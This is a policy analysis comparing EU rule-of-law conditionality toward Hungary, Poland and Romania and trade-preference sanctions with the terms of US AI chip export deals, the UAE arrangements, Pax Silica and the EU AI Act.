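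Ponta gave up a goal he could have achieved, even though the EU had not threatened to fine Romania or suspend its rights. But other members were already keeping Romania out of Schengen, so he still had something to lose. Voters and governing parties also viewed the EU favourably, so a public quarrel with the Commission was politically damaging at home. The Constitutional Court helped too, by insisting on the turnout rule itself.

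Orbán was in a stronger position when the EU criticised him in the same period. Hungary had been in Schengen since 2007, and his two-thirds majority let him change the constitution openly, without emergency decrees that a court might strike down. Romania's retreat therefore suggests that criticism can stop a government partway through a rushed and legally doubtful move, especially if that government still wants something from its critics. Criticism seems less likely to stop a government that has the votes to do the same thing lawfully.

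### Why the EU never used Article 7 to the full

Article 7 has three stages, and the accused state does not vote at any of them. First, four-fifths of the governments can declare that a member is at clear risk of seriously breaching the EU's values. The governments can then unanimously declare that a serious and persistent breach exists. After that declaration, a qualified majority, which is a weighted majority that no single state can block, can suspend rights such as the member's vote.

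The Commission opened the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened it against Hungary in September 2018. Each country promised to veto any declaration that the other was in breach, so the procedure could not advance to its later stages. *Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link* (Marović and Barbullushi, 2026) concludes that the procedure served as a political signal and did not change Hungary's behaviour.

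The EU could not suspend either country's vote because that required unanimity. Declaring a risk required only 21 of the 26 other members, but the governments never did so and held hearings year after year instead. Many were reluctant to judge a fellow government, and a formal warning meant little when everyone knew that the penalty could not follow.

Elections ended the stalemate. The Commission withdrew its case against Poland in May 2024, five months after Donald Tusk's government took office. Hungary's case was still open when ministers discussed it on 16 June 2026, according to *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026). The EPP Group, the centre-right group in the European Parliament that includes Péter Magyar's party Tisza, argued in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* that the case should be closed because Hungary was no longer breaching EU values. By September, members of the Parliament were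 preparing to close it, according to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026).

The Court of Justice has since made it possible to enforce the EU's founding values without other governments' votes. On 21 April 2026 it ruled against a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted minors' access to content about homosexuality and transgender people. For the first time, it found that a member had breached the founding values as well as particular EU rules. The Commission can now bring such cases as ordinary infringement proceedings, but Wahl notes that the court limited them to "manifest and particularly serious breaches". The ruling came nearly five years after the law was passed, and nine days after Hungarians voted Orbán out.

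### Three ways to freeze a member's money

From 2021 the EU could withhold much larger sums, and no single friendly government could block this. Bakó, in *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality*, distinguishes the 2020 budget conditionality regulation from the conditions on other funds. The regulation lets the Commission propose a suspension, which the member governments decide on by qualified majority. The regulation covers only breaches of the rule of law that endanger EU money, such as rigged public contracts.

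Two other sources of money came with conditions that the Commission could enforce by itself. The recovery fund, which the EU created after the Covid-19 pandemic, pays out when a government reaches agreed milestones. To receive cohesion funds, which support poorer regions, a member must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. By the earlier test for continued compliance, the penalty had become both larger and more likely.

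The two governments most at risk from the regulation weakened it before it took effect. In late 2020 Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's seven-year budget and lifted their veto only after the other leaders agreed that the Commission would wait for a court ruling before using its new power. The Court of Justice upheld the regulation in February 2022. The Commission announced its first case, against Hungary, two days after Orbán won re-election that April.

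### Hungary's money

In December 2022 the EU's governments suspended €6.3 billion, 55% of the commitments in three of Hungary's cohesion programmes. The reasons included problems in public procurement, conflicts of interest, weak prosecution of corruption and the "public interest trusts", foundations that ran most Hungarian universities and often had Orbán's allies on their boards. The EU also stopped new grants to these trusts. Other conditions blocked the rest of Hungary's nearly €22 billion in cohesion money, as well as its money from the recovery fund.

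The table shows the main sums.

| Money | Main demand | Under Orbán | After the April 2026 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6.3 billion in cohesion funds | Cleaner procurement and rules for the trusts | Frozen, and about €2.1 billion expired | The EU released the remaining €4.2 billion in October |
| €10.2 billion in cohesion funds | More independent courts | Released in December 2023 | No change |
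| €2.2 billion in cohesion funds | Academic freedom | Frozen | Available if Hungary phases out the trusts |
| About €10 billion from the recovery fund | 27 "super milestones", mostly on courts and corruption, and about 100 others | Almost all withheld | The Commission found 126 of 127 conditions met in November |

The freeze produced some reforms under Orbán. Hungary created an Integrity Authority to look for misuse of EU money, and in 2023 it gave a council of judges more power over the running of the courts. Marović and Barbullushi describe such reforms as narrowly designed to satisfy the EU while leaving political control of key institutions in place. In December 2024 the Commission rejected a Hungarian law on the trusts because it did not adequately address conflicts of interest on their boards, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently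 addressed breaches*. In July 2025 the Commission found that Hungary had made no progress on any but one of the main recommendations it received in 2024, as a European Parliament resolution (2025) noted.

The €10.2 billion that Hungary received in December 2023 shows how hard it is to tell a reward for reform from a political bargain. The Commission judged that Hungary's new law on the courts met its conditions. According to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023), officials in Budapest notified Brussels of the last legal change early that afternoon, and the Commission confirmed its decision shortly after 5.30 p.m. The next day, EU leaders had to agree unanimously to open membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán opposed the talks, but he left the room and let the decision pass. The Commission also rewarded the court reform within a day of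 Hungary's parliament passing a law that created an office to investigate people suspected of serving foreign interests. A lawyer advising the Court of Justice later concluded that this law breached EU law in several ways, including by restricting free expression.

Under Magyar, Hungary moved far faster. On 29 May 2026, less than three weeks after he took office, Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on the reforms that would release the money. The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026) reported that the last €2.2 billion of cohesion money depended on academic freedom, and that Hungary needed to do more on the child protection law. Hungary's parliament amended more than 100 laws over the summer, according to Euronews' *Hungary says it has met all conditions* (2026). Hungary also joined the European Public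 Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had always refused to join it.

On 9 September Hungary notified the Commission that it had dealt with the problems behind the 2022 suspension, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). The EU's governments ended the suspension in October, which also restored Hungary's access to the Erasmus+ exchange programme and Horizon Europe research grants, as Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reported.

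In late November the Commission had not yet made its final decision on the recovery money. The one condition for this payment that Hungary had met only in part was a report on how well its tax rules work, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). Hungary had two months to respond. The Commission may reduce the payment, but the penalty would probably be minimal, according to sources cited in Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

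### Poland's money

The EU never used the budget regulation against Poland, but it withheld recovery money over how Poland disciplined judges. The Commission wanted Poland to abolish the Supreme Court chamber that punished judges, stop disciplining judges for applying EU law, and review the cases of those already suspended. It approved Poland's recovery plan in June 2022 but made payment depend on these changes.

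The PiS government partly complied. In 2022 it replaced the chamber with a new one, which the Commission considered insufficient. A second law, in early 2023, would have moved disciplinary cases to another court. President Duda, an ally of PiS, sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal, which PiS had filled with its own choices. The judges there were disputing who was their president, which delayed a ruling for months and held up the government's EU money.

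After Tusk took office in December 2023, his government presented a plan to restore judicial independence, joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office and stopped disciplining judges for following EU law. In February 2024 the Commission gave Poland access to as much as €137 billion, about €60 billion from the recovery fund and the rest from cohesion funds, although Poland had not yet changed the main laws on its courts. This left the EU with much less to offer in return for completing the reform, though the president's veto would have made completing it difficult anyway.

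Morijn and Scheppele, two legal scholars whom Wahl cites, think the Commission released Poland's money too quickly. In May 2026 they urged it not to do the same with Hungary, and to pay only once new laws were in force and officials were applying them. Hungary's legislation that summer met the first condition more clearly than the second, because in July the Commission still found few prosecutions and final judgments for corruption among senior officials.

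### Was it the money or the elections?

The fairest test of money alone is the period from December 2022 to April 2026, when the EU was withholding billions from Hungary and Orbán was still in power. His government made enough changes to recover €10.2 billion, but it let about €2.1 billion expire and went without most of Hungary's share of the recovery fund. The next government faced largely the same demands and met nearly all of them in under five months, so the change of government mattered more than the size of the reward.

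This fits the external incentives model if one counts what Orbán stood to lose from the reforms. Hungary would have gained an extra €10 billion, roughly 5% of its yearly economic output. But independent prosecutors might have investigated his allies, and an independent press might have led to his defeat in the next election. For Magyar, the same reforms weakened his opponents and kept a campaign promise to secure the EU's money.

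The freeze may also have helped Magyar win, since it gave him that promise to make and left Orbán with less money to spend. How much it helped is unknown, because Hungarians had other reasons to want a change, including corruption and a weak economy. PiS lost power in Poland under similar circumstances, but it had governed for eight years, and many governments would be in trouble by then anyway. A supplier of AI chips could hardly count on its sanctions to bring down a government, and sanctions could not work this way in a state without competitive elections.

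Money seems to have had a clearer effect on the speed of reform after the election. The recovery fund required governments to reach their milestones by 31 August 2026, and the Hungarian minister responsible said that Magyar had told him "not to leave a single euro cent behind". But the fund makes its last payments in 2026, and Hungary's first request was also its final one. Once the Commission pays, the EU can no longer use this money as leverage, just as it could no longer withhold membership after Hungary joined in 2004. Cohesion funding will continue, so the EU will still be able to withhold that money if Hungary stops applying its new laws.

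### Trade preferences for countries outside the EU

The EU also attaches conditions to tariff cuts for poorer countries, most of which have no prospect of joining. Under its GSP+ scheme, it removes tariffs on about two-thirds of product categories for vulnerable developing countries that ratify and apply 27 international conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. Another scheme, Everything But Arms, gives the least developed countries duty-free access for all goods except weapons. They do not have to ratify anything first, but the EU can withdraw the preferences for serious and systematic violations of human or labour rights.

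The EU withdrew Sri Lanka's GSP+ trade preferences in August 2010. A Commission investigation had found that Sri Lanka was failing to apply three human rights conventions, including the one against torture, during and after the last phase of its civil war. The EU offered to delay the withdrawal if the government accepted a list of conditions, but President Mahinda Rajapaksa refused. About €1.2 billion of exports a year, mostly clothing, had benefited from GSP+. Sri Lanka fell back on the ordinary scheme, under which clothing faces a 9.6% duty. If all these exports had faced that rate, the extra duty would have been about €115 million a year.

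Rajapaksa's government did not give way in the next four years. In January 2015 voters replaced him with Maithripala Sirisena, whose government limited the president's powers, ratified the convention against enforced disappearances and applied to rejoin the scheme. The EU restored the preferences in May 2017. Sri Lanka had also promised to replace its Prevention of Terrorism Act, which allows long detention without trial, but had not done so when Sirisena left office in 2019. In 2021 the European Parliament called on the Commission to consider withdrawing the preferences again, and in 2022 Sri Lanka amended the act but did not repeal it.

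Cambodia's conduct did not improve even that much. In 2017 a court dissolved the main opposition party, shortly after the authorities arrested its leader, Kem Sokha. In August 2020 the EU restored tariffs on about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to it, worth €1 billion a year. It left most clothing duty-free, which spared factory workers but reduced the pressure on the government. Two months later Cambodia signed a free trade agreement with China. In 2023 a court sentenced Kem Sokha to 27 years, and the authorities barred the largest remaining opposition party from the election.

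These two cases make trade threats look weaker than they are, because the EU withdraws preferences only after a threat has failed. In El Salvador, a threat succeeded. The country ratified two labour conventions in 2006 to qualify for the preferences, but its supreme court then ruled that part of one, on the right to form unions, was unconstitutional. The EU opened an investigation in 2008, El Salvador amended its constitution the following year, and the investigation ended without any loss of trade. The EU asked less of El Salvador's leaders, who had to let public employees organise, than of Cambodia's, who would have had to risk losing an election.

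Moonhawk Kim's *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012), a statistical study of labour rights in countries that signed trade agreements with the United States, found that the prospect of a reward had a similar effect. Protection improved mainly before signing, as governments tried to make themselves acceptable partners, and the agreements had little further effect afterwards. Countries could have kept their earlier gains without adding to them, so this is not evidence that they relapsed. But it suggests that the penalties in the agreements, which applied only after signing, did less to improve labour rights than the wish to secure an agreement.

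The EU's agreements seem to work differently. Evgeny Postnikov and Ida Bastiaens found in *Does dialogue work?* (2014) that labour rights improved after agreements with the EU took effect, although the EU relied on discussion with governments and civil society rather than threats of sanctions. This result is hard to compare with the one for the United States because the two chose different partners. Still, the EU result is a reason not to dismiss monitoring and advice, which also helped Romania's prosecutors.

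### Writing penalties into accession treaties

Marović and Barbullushi want the EU to settle the penalties before a state joins. Their proposal, for the Balkans in Europe Policy Advisory Group (BiEPAG), would use accession treaties to give the Commission a lasting duty to assess each new member's courts, prosecutors, anti-corruption work and media. The treaty would link EU funds to performance in these areas. It could also phase in access to Schengen, EU agencies and sensitive parts of the single market, and a state whose performance declined would lose some of that access. Governments would impose penalties by qualified majority based on the Commission's findings, so a single ally of the state could not block them.

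Croatia is a partial precedent. Its treaty let the EU postpone its entry if monitoring after signature revealed serious failings, and Marović and Barbullushi credit this threat with late reforms to Croatia's courts and anti-corruption bodies. The threat ended when Croatia joined in 2013. They find that since then, reforms that bring in EU money have moved ahead predictably, while those affecting the media, prosecutors and political appointments have been slow or have stalled.

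The proposal's main strength is its timing, because a country that still wants to join will accept penalties that it would veto as a member, as Hungary and Poland tried to do in 2020. The evidence that penalties work is more mixed than Marović and Barbullushi suggest when they write that financial conditionality works and "everything else mostly doesn't". Romania retreated in 2012 without losing any money, while Orbán held out for years despite losing a great deal of it. Penalties in a treaty might do the most good early, before a government has taken control of the courts and has more to fear from giving up that control.

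They would also apply only to new members. If Montenegro weakened its prosecutors, it could lose funds under a treaty that did not bind Italy or France. Marović and Barbullushi reject permanent second-class membership and would leave a new member's vote intact, but its citizens might still see the arrangement as second-class. Bakó warns that conditions that seem to target only "suspicious" states, often in the east, could deepen divisions within the EU. She also notes that the European Court of Auditors found the existing financial conditions inconsistently applied and poorly documented.

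Unequal treatment could make the penalties less effective as well as less fair. Sedelmeier and Lacatus found that the CVM influenced Romania largely because Romanians regarded the EU as a legitimate judge. They thought that singling out two countries and tying Schengen entry to unrelated benchmarks put that legitimacy at risk. A government facing a penalty that its neighbours escape can tell voters that the EU is punishing the country rather than its leaders. The EU could hold every member to the same conditions, but it could not use the prospect of entry to persuade the older members to accept them.

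## What AI access deals have asked for in return

The EU asked candidate states to change their own laws and institutions, but AI suppliers have mostly asked for other things. The published terms of the main access arrangements made between 2024 and December 2026 did not require any partner state to adopt its own AI safety rules.

Most AI access deals asked for security against diversion, through guarded data centres, checks on customers and limits on who may rent computing power. Many also asked for political or commercial alignment, such as investment in the United States or a preference for American suppliers. The EU's AI Act does require safety, but from companies that want to sell models in Europe, and it places no requirements on their home governments.

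### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Exporters could ship advanced chips to 18 close allies and partners without a licence. They could expect to be refused a licence for countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

Every other country was allocated the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to the end of 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. Small orders did not count towards the allocation. A government could double its allocation by signing an arrangement with Washington that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean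 energy policy with American ones. This was the rule's most direct offer to states, and in return Washington mainly asked for alignment and protection against diversion.

Large companies could avoid the national allocations by becoming validated end users. The bureau had opened this programme to data centres in October 2024. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained that an operator that met strict standards for physical security and cybersecurity could receive chips under one general authorisation instead of a separate licence for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule split the programme into two types of status. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centres almost anywhere. Companies from other countries not under an arms embargo could apply for "national" status, which covered named locations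 up to a set size.

A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with a million chips could therefore place up to 250,000 outside the United States and allied countries, but it would have needed at least four countries to host that many, because each could receive no more than 70,000.

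The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the controls would have covered fewer existing models each time a better open model came out.

The bureau promised access to countries and companies that accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". It named dangers that safety researchers worry about, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the measures it described were meant to stop unauthorized people from obtaining chips or stealing model weights. A country could not move into the top tier by setting up a testing institute.

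The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out whether recipients would have complied. Most of the duties were due to start on 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The basic security duties for validated end users were not due until 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

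Some older controls stayed in force. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. The bureau formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during the preceding eighteen months which parts were still valid.

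A company that had prepared early would have paid for expensive security it no longer needed to get chips. In the external incentives model, the episode weakened the threat of withholding chips from most countries outside the embargoed group, because they could now buy them whether or not they met the conditions. It also gave buyers a reason to wait before preparing for the next American rule.

### Leverage reimposed in November 2026

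For those eighteen months, most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil could import advanced American chips without a licence. The rule of 19 November 2026 ended this. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had determined that the five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The bureau published the rule without first asking for comments, but will accept them until 19 January 2027.

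The EU had no way to make a member apply again, but the United States restored a licence requirement three days after making the text public. This supports the argument that a chip supplier can keep its leverage. But the requirement applies only to future deliveries, so buyers keep the chips they imported while the controls were loose.

The controls on remote access do reach those older chips if the owner starts renting enough computing power to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold in H100s is

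12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760

This is under 1% of the 100,000 H100s in the largest data centre of September 2024. Reaching it would take fewer of the newer, faster chips. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres.

Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains "significant but contestable" claims about whether earlier deals of this kind were legal. An operator that believed it was following the law and now learns that the US government disagrees may reasonably doubt that following the new rule will protect it later.

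Nearly everything in the November rule concerns diversion, though it also encourages some commercial alignment. Its exemption for American-owned companies makes hosting them more attractive than building a national competitor. A government that wants to get off the list has good reason to improve its customs checks and find out who is renting its data centres, but no reason to start testing AI models.

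The United States set similar conditions on chip sales to China itself in January 2026, when it began to review some of them case by case. According to the text prepared for the Federal Register, the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips do not exceed the exporter's description, but the rules do not require anyone to test the models that the buyer trains on them.

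### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in accepting conditions in return for access. Its leading AI company, G42, is based in Abu Dhabi and has close ties to the ruling family. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. It had also sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment.

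The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances that they would develop and deploy AI in a secure, trusted and responsible way. "Responsible" might cover testing a model for dangerous abilities, so this is one of the few hints of a safety requirement in any American chip deal. But the promise came from the companies, and the UAE did not have to pass a law or set up an institute to check that they kept it.

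In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE agreed on a wider framework for cooperation on AI, alongside plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE made a commercial promise to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. Its other promises mostly concerned the diversion of American technology. It agreed to protect that technology from diversion and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones.

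The chips came later, under individual licences. Microsoft said it got permission in September 2025 to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much faster GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The UAE resembled an EU candidate at this stage, because the US government could refuse its next request.

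On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department made most of these licences unnecessary. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the following can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without one:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

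Other Emirati companies still need a licence for chips, despite press reports, noted in the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, that chips were licence-free for the whole country. Even MGX, an Emirati investment company, received only a promise that officials would look favourably on its applications, although Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* included it among the beneficiaries.

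#### The reasons the Commerce Department gave

The department gave its reasons in the rule and in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026):

- The UAE is a Major Defense Partner of the United States, and helped it against Iran and in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign of 2026.
- It is a commercial and logistics hub, and the largest trading partner of the United States in the Middle East.
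- It has invested over $1 trillion in the United States.
- It is committed to preventing the diversion of American technology, and is a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods. An American export control officer is stationed there to work with the local authorities.
- The two countries agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI, and the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

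Only the export controls have much to do with how the UAE handles the technology, and nothing on the list concerns the safety of AI systems there. Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, described the decision as recognition of the country's export controls and compliance, according to Varghese. He may be right, but the UAE also gave military help and made huge investments, so we can't tell which of these led to the decision.

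The EU at least published reports that let a candidate compare its progress with its neighbours'. A country that wanted to follow the UAE could improve its export controls, but it could hardly invest a trillion dollars or become important in a war with Iran. If Malaysia's government thinks the UAE really got access because of its investment and wartime importance, the UAE's example gives it little incentive to reform.

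#### What the UAE still has to do

The approval for government agencies has no expiry date, but the approval for G42 and Core42 runs out on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. If the two companies have not become American by then, they must apply again. This is an extreme form of commercial alignment, because becoming American would be the simplest way for them to keep their access.

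Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the approved list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The decision depends on American security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant can comply and how it has behaved before. The government's approval does not cover state-owned corporations or government contractors, so an agency cannot simply pass its chips to them.

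Exporters must still keep records and check who will use the chips, what for, and whether sanctions apply, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). The July rule also left in place a separate part of the regulations that restricts particular uses and users. The November rule added its worldwide remote-access control to that part. Approved Emirati companies therefore appear to need a licence to provide Chinese customers with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power.

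The bureau expects the July rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all the goods it covers. Each of those applications let officials ask how the buyer had behaved and refuse the licence if they were not satisfied. They can still withdraw the UAE's favoured status, but that would be a much larger decision than refusing one order, and it would anger a military partner.

G42 has proposed a system that would continuously show where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether their use was authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. If it worked, the system would provide much better evidence about diversion than occasional audits, but it would not provide evidence about safety.

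By early December 2026 the new terms had been in force for less than five months, too short a time to show whether compliance will last. Suppose there was a 20% chance each year that an approved recipient would commit a serious breach. The chance of a clean first five months would then be

0.8<sup>5/12</sup> ≈ 0.91

Even a perfect record over this period would hardly distinguish a reliable partner from a fairly unreliable one. G42 also has a strong incentive to behave well until its approval comes up in April. The government agencies are a better test of lasting compliance because they already have open-ended access, although Washington could still revoke it.

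### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led group that Kazakhstan joined in June 2026, offers a much wider set of countries a partnership on AI supply chains. It has produced three main texts.

| Text | Signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Seven at first, 25 by August 2026 | Secure supply chains for AI |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, June 2026 | 35 | Innovation, investment and "pro-innovation regulation" |
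| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten | Protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure |

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel were the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and others joined them at the June summit, where the European Commission signed for the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Counts of the signatories vary. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

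#### What members receive

The founding declaration, *The Pax Silica Declaration* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025), says members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across every level of AI technology, from minerals to models. It does not say how many chips a member can expect or how soon.

The United States has since announced some specific benefits. Pax Pass would speed trusted shipments through customs, starting in Panama, and Foundry School would develop advanced manufacturing courses with Stanford University, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). Washington promised $50 million for Pax Pass and said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much, if any, the government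 had spent.

Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results after the June summit and warned that the initiative would lose relevance unless partners saw clear benefits. Under the external incentives model, this is a small and uncertain reward. It could persuade a partner to sign, but probably not to pass an unpopular law.

Joining Pax Silica does not guarantee easy access to chips either. Singapore, one of the seven founders, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026, promising closer cooperation in protecting sensitive technology. The next day the Commerce Department released the rule that put Singapore on its list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion. The UAE was not a founder, and it had received its licence-free access four months earlier for reasons that included military help. A government comparing the two could conclude that its other dealings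 with Washington matter more for getting chips than joining Pax Silica does.

#### Whether anything binds

Pax Silica has no equivalent of an accession treaty. In the December declaration, the signatories "affirm", "recognize" and "encourage", and in the June statement they plan, aim and express a desire. Neither text sets deadlines, requires inspections or imposes penalties.

The San Francisco Declaration goes a little further. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain agreed on a common framework for identifying technologies and infrastructure that need protection, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). These include goods and knowledge that a hostile state could steal for military advantage, as well as ports, energy networks and data systems. The declaration also calls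 for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect them and proposes five working groups. The groups might eventually produce rules that members can be held to, but the declaration does not specify how governments will carry out their commitments or who will check that they do.

#### What the declarations say about safety

The December declaration calls "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity but does not explain what makes a system trustworthy. Its practical measures concern investment, minerals, networks and unfair trade. One of the working groups proposed in November would cover the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The group could in principle study dangerous models, but the declaration mostly discusses theft, hostile control and disruption.

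The June statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, emphasises growth over safety rules. Its signatories support policies that advance innovation and promote investment, and want companies to be able to test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI. The news service MLex summarised this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, said at the summit, "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction."

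This does not stop a signatory from regulating AI. Japan and Britain, which have both signed Pax Silica's founding declaration, run public institutes that test models. A government could also argue that good safety rules encourage investment by making AI more trustworthy. But a finance minister who wanted to cut the testing budget could quote the June statement, which contains little that a safety minister could use in reply.

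Safety conditions might fit more naturally into another scheme. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that leaders at the June 2026 G7 summit discussed giving "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models. A developer worried about misuse would have good reason to ask how a partner tests models and reports incidents before giving it the most capable ones. But "trusted" could just as easily mean politically friendly, and the June cut-off affected even close allies.

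### The AI Act as a condition of market entry

The EU's AI Act makes safety a standing condition of selling in Europe. A developer of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, give information to companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Some of these duties are lighter for open models.

Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other attacks. A developer whose model passes the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. The American chip deals leave out safety commitments like these.

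The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Unlike accession, market entry does not use up the EU's leverage. A company that stops testing its models can lose existing sales, and companies must satisfy the law again with each new model. The Commission can also act without first getting 26 governments to agree. The AI Act is therefore more like the EU's ordinary single-market rules, which new members mostly kept following, than its conditions on democracy.

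Much of the response so far came before the Commission could fine anyone. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that details how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The American companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. Meta still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does.

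The signatures are weak evidence that market access changed what companies do. Several signatories already tested their models for dangerous abilities and published safety policies, so the code may have required them to change little. The same selection problem arises with EU candidates that wanted to reform anyway. Meta and xAI are more informative cases because they objected to some of the demands. If Meta now tests and reports as thoroughly as the companies that signed, the threat of losing European sales would be a plausible explanation.

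Companies can also respond by withholding their models from the EU. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming model there that handled both images and text, blaming the unpredictability of European regulation. Its main complaint at the time was about privacy law, but a developer could do the same over safety tests. If the most capable models reached Europe a few months late, European companies would press their governments to relax the law. And a foreign developer that earns nothing in Europe has little reason to fear a fine based on its turnover, even if Europeans can download its weights.

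The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so nobody can yet say how it will use them. Its record on other EU law gives some reason to doubt that it will use them firmly. Kelemen and Pavone found that it held back from enforcement when it feared losing governments' support. A dispute over an American model could also become a trade dispute with the United States, which would give the Commission another reason to prefer quiet talks.

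### How many deals depend on a partner's safety rules

This section discusses nine American and European arrangements with partners, counting the three Pax Silica texts separately. The table sorts what partners are asked for in return.

| Arrangement | Security against diversion | Political and commercial alignment | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Removing Huawei equipment | Leaving Chinese firms, using Microsoft's cloud | A general promise of responsible AI, made by the companies |
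| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Secure data centres, limits on chips and weights | Best terms for close allies | Protecting weights from theft |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Stronger protection of American technology | Matching investment | None in its main terms |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Checks on users and uses | Military help, investment, pressure on G42 to become American | None |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Licences, limits on remote access | Easier terms for American-owned companies | None |
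| Pax Silica, three texts | Protecting sensitive technology | Trusted suppliers, lighter regulation | General words about trust and security |
| EU AI Act | None | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security, from companies |

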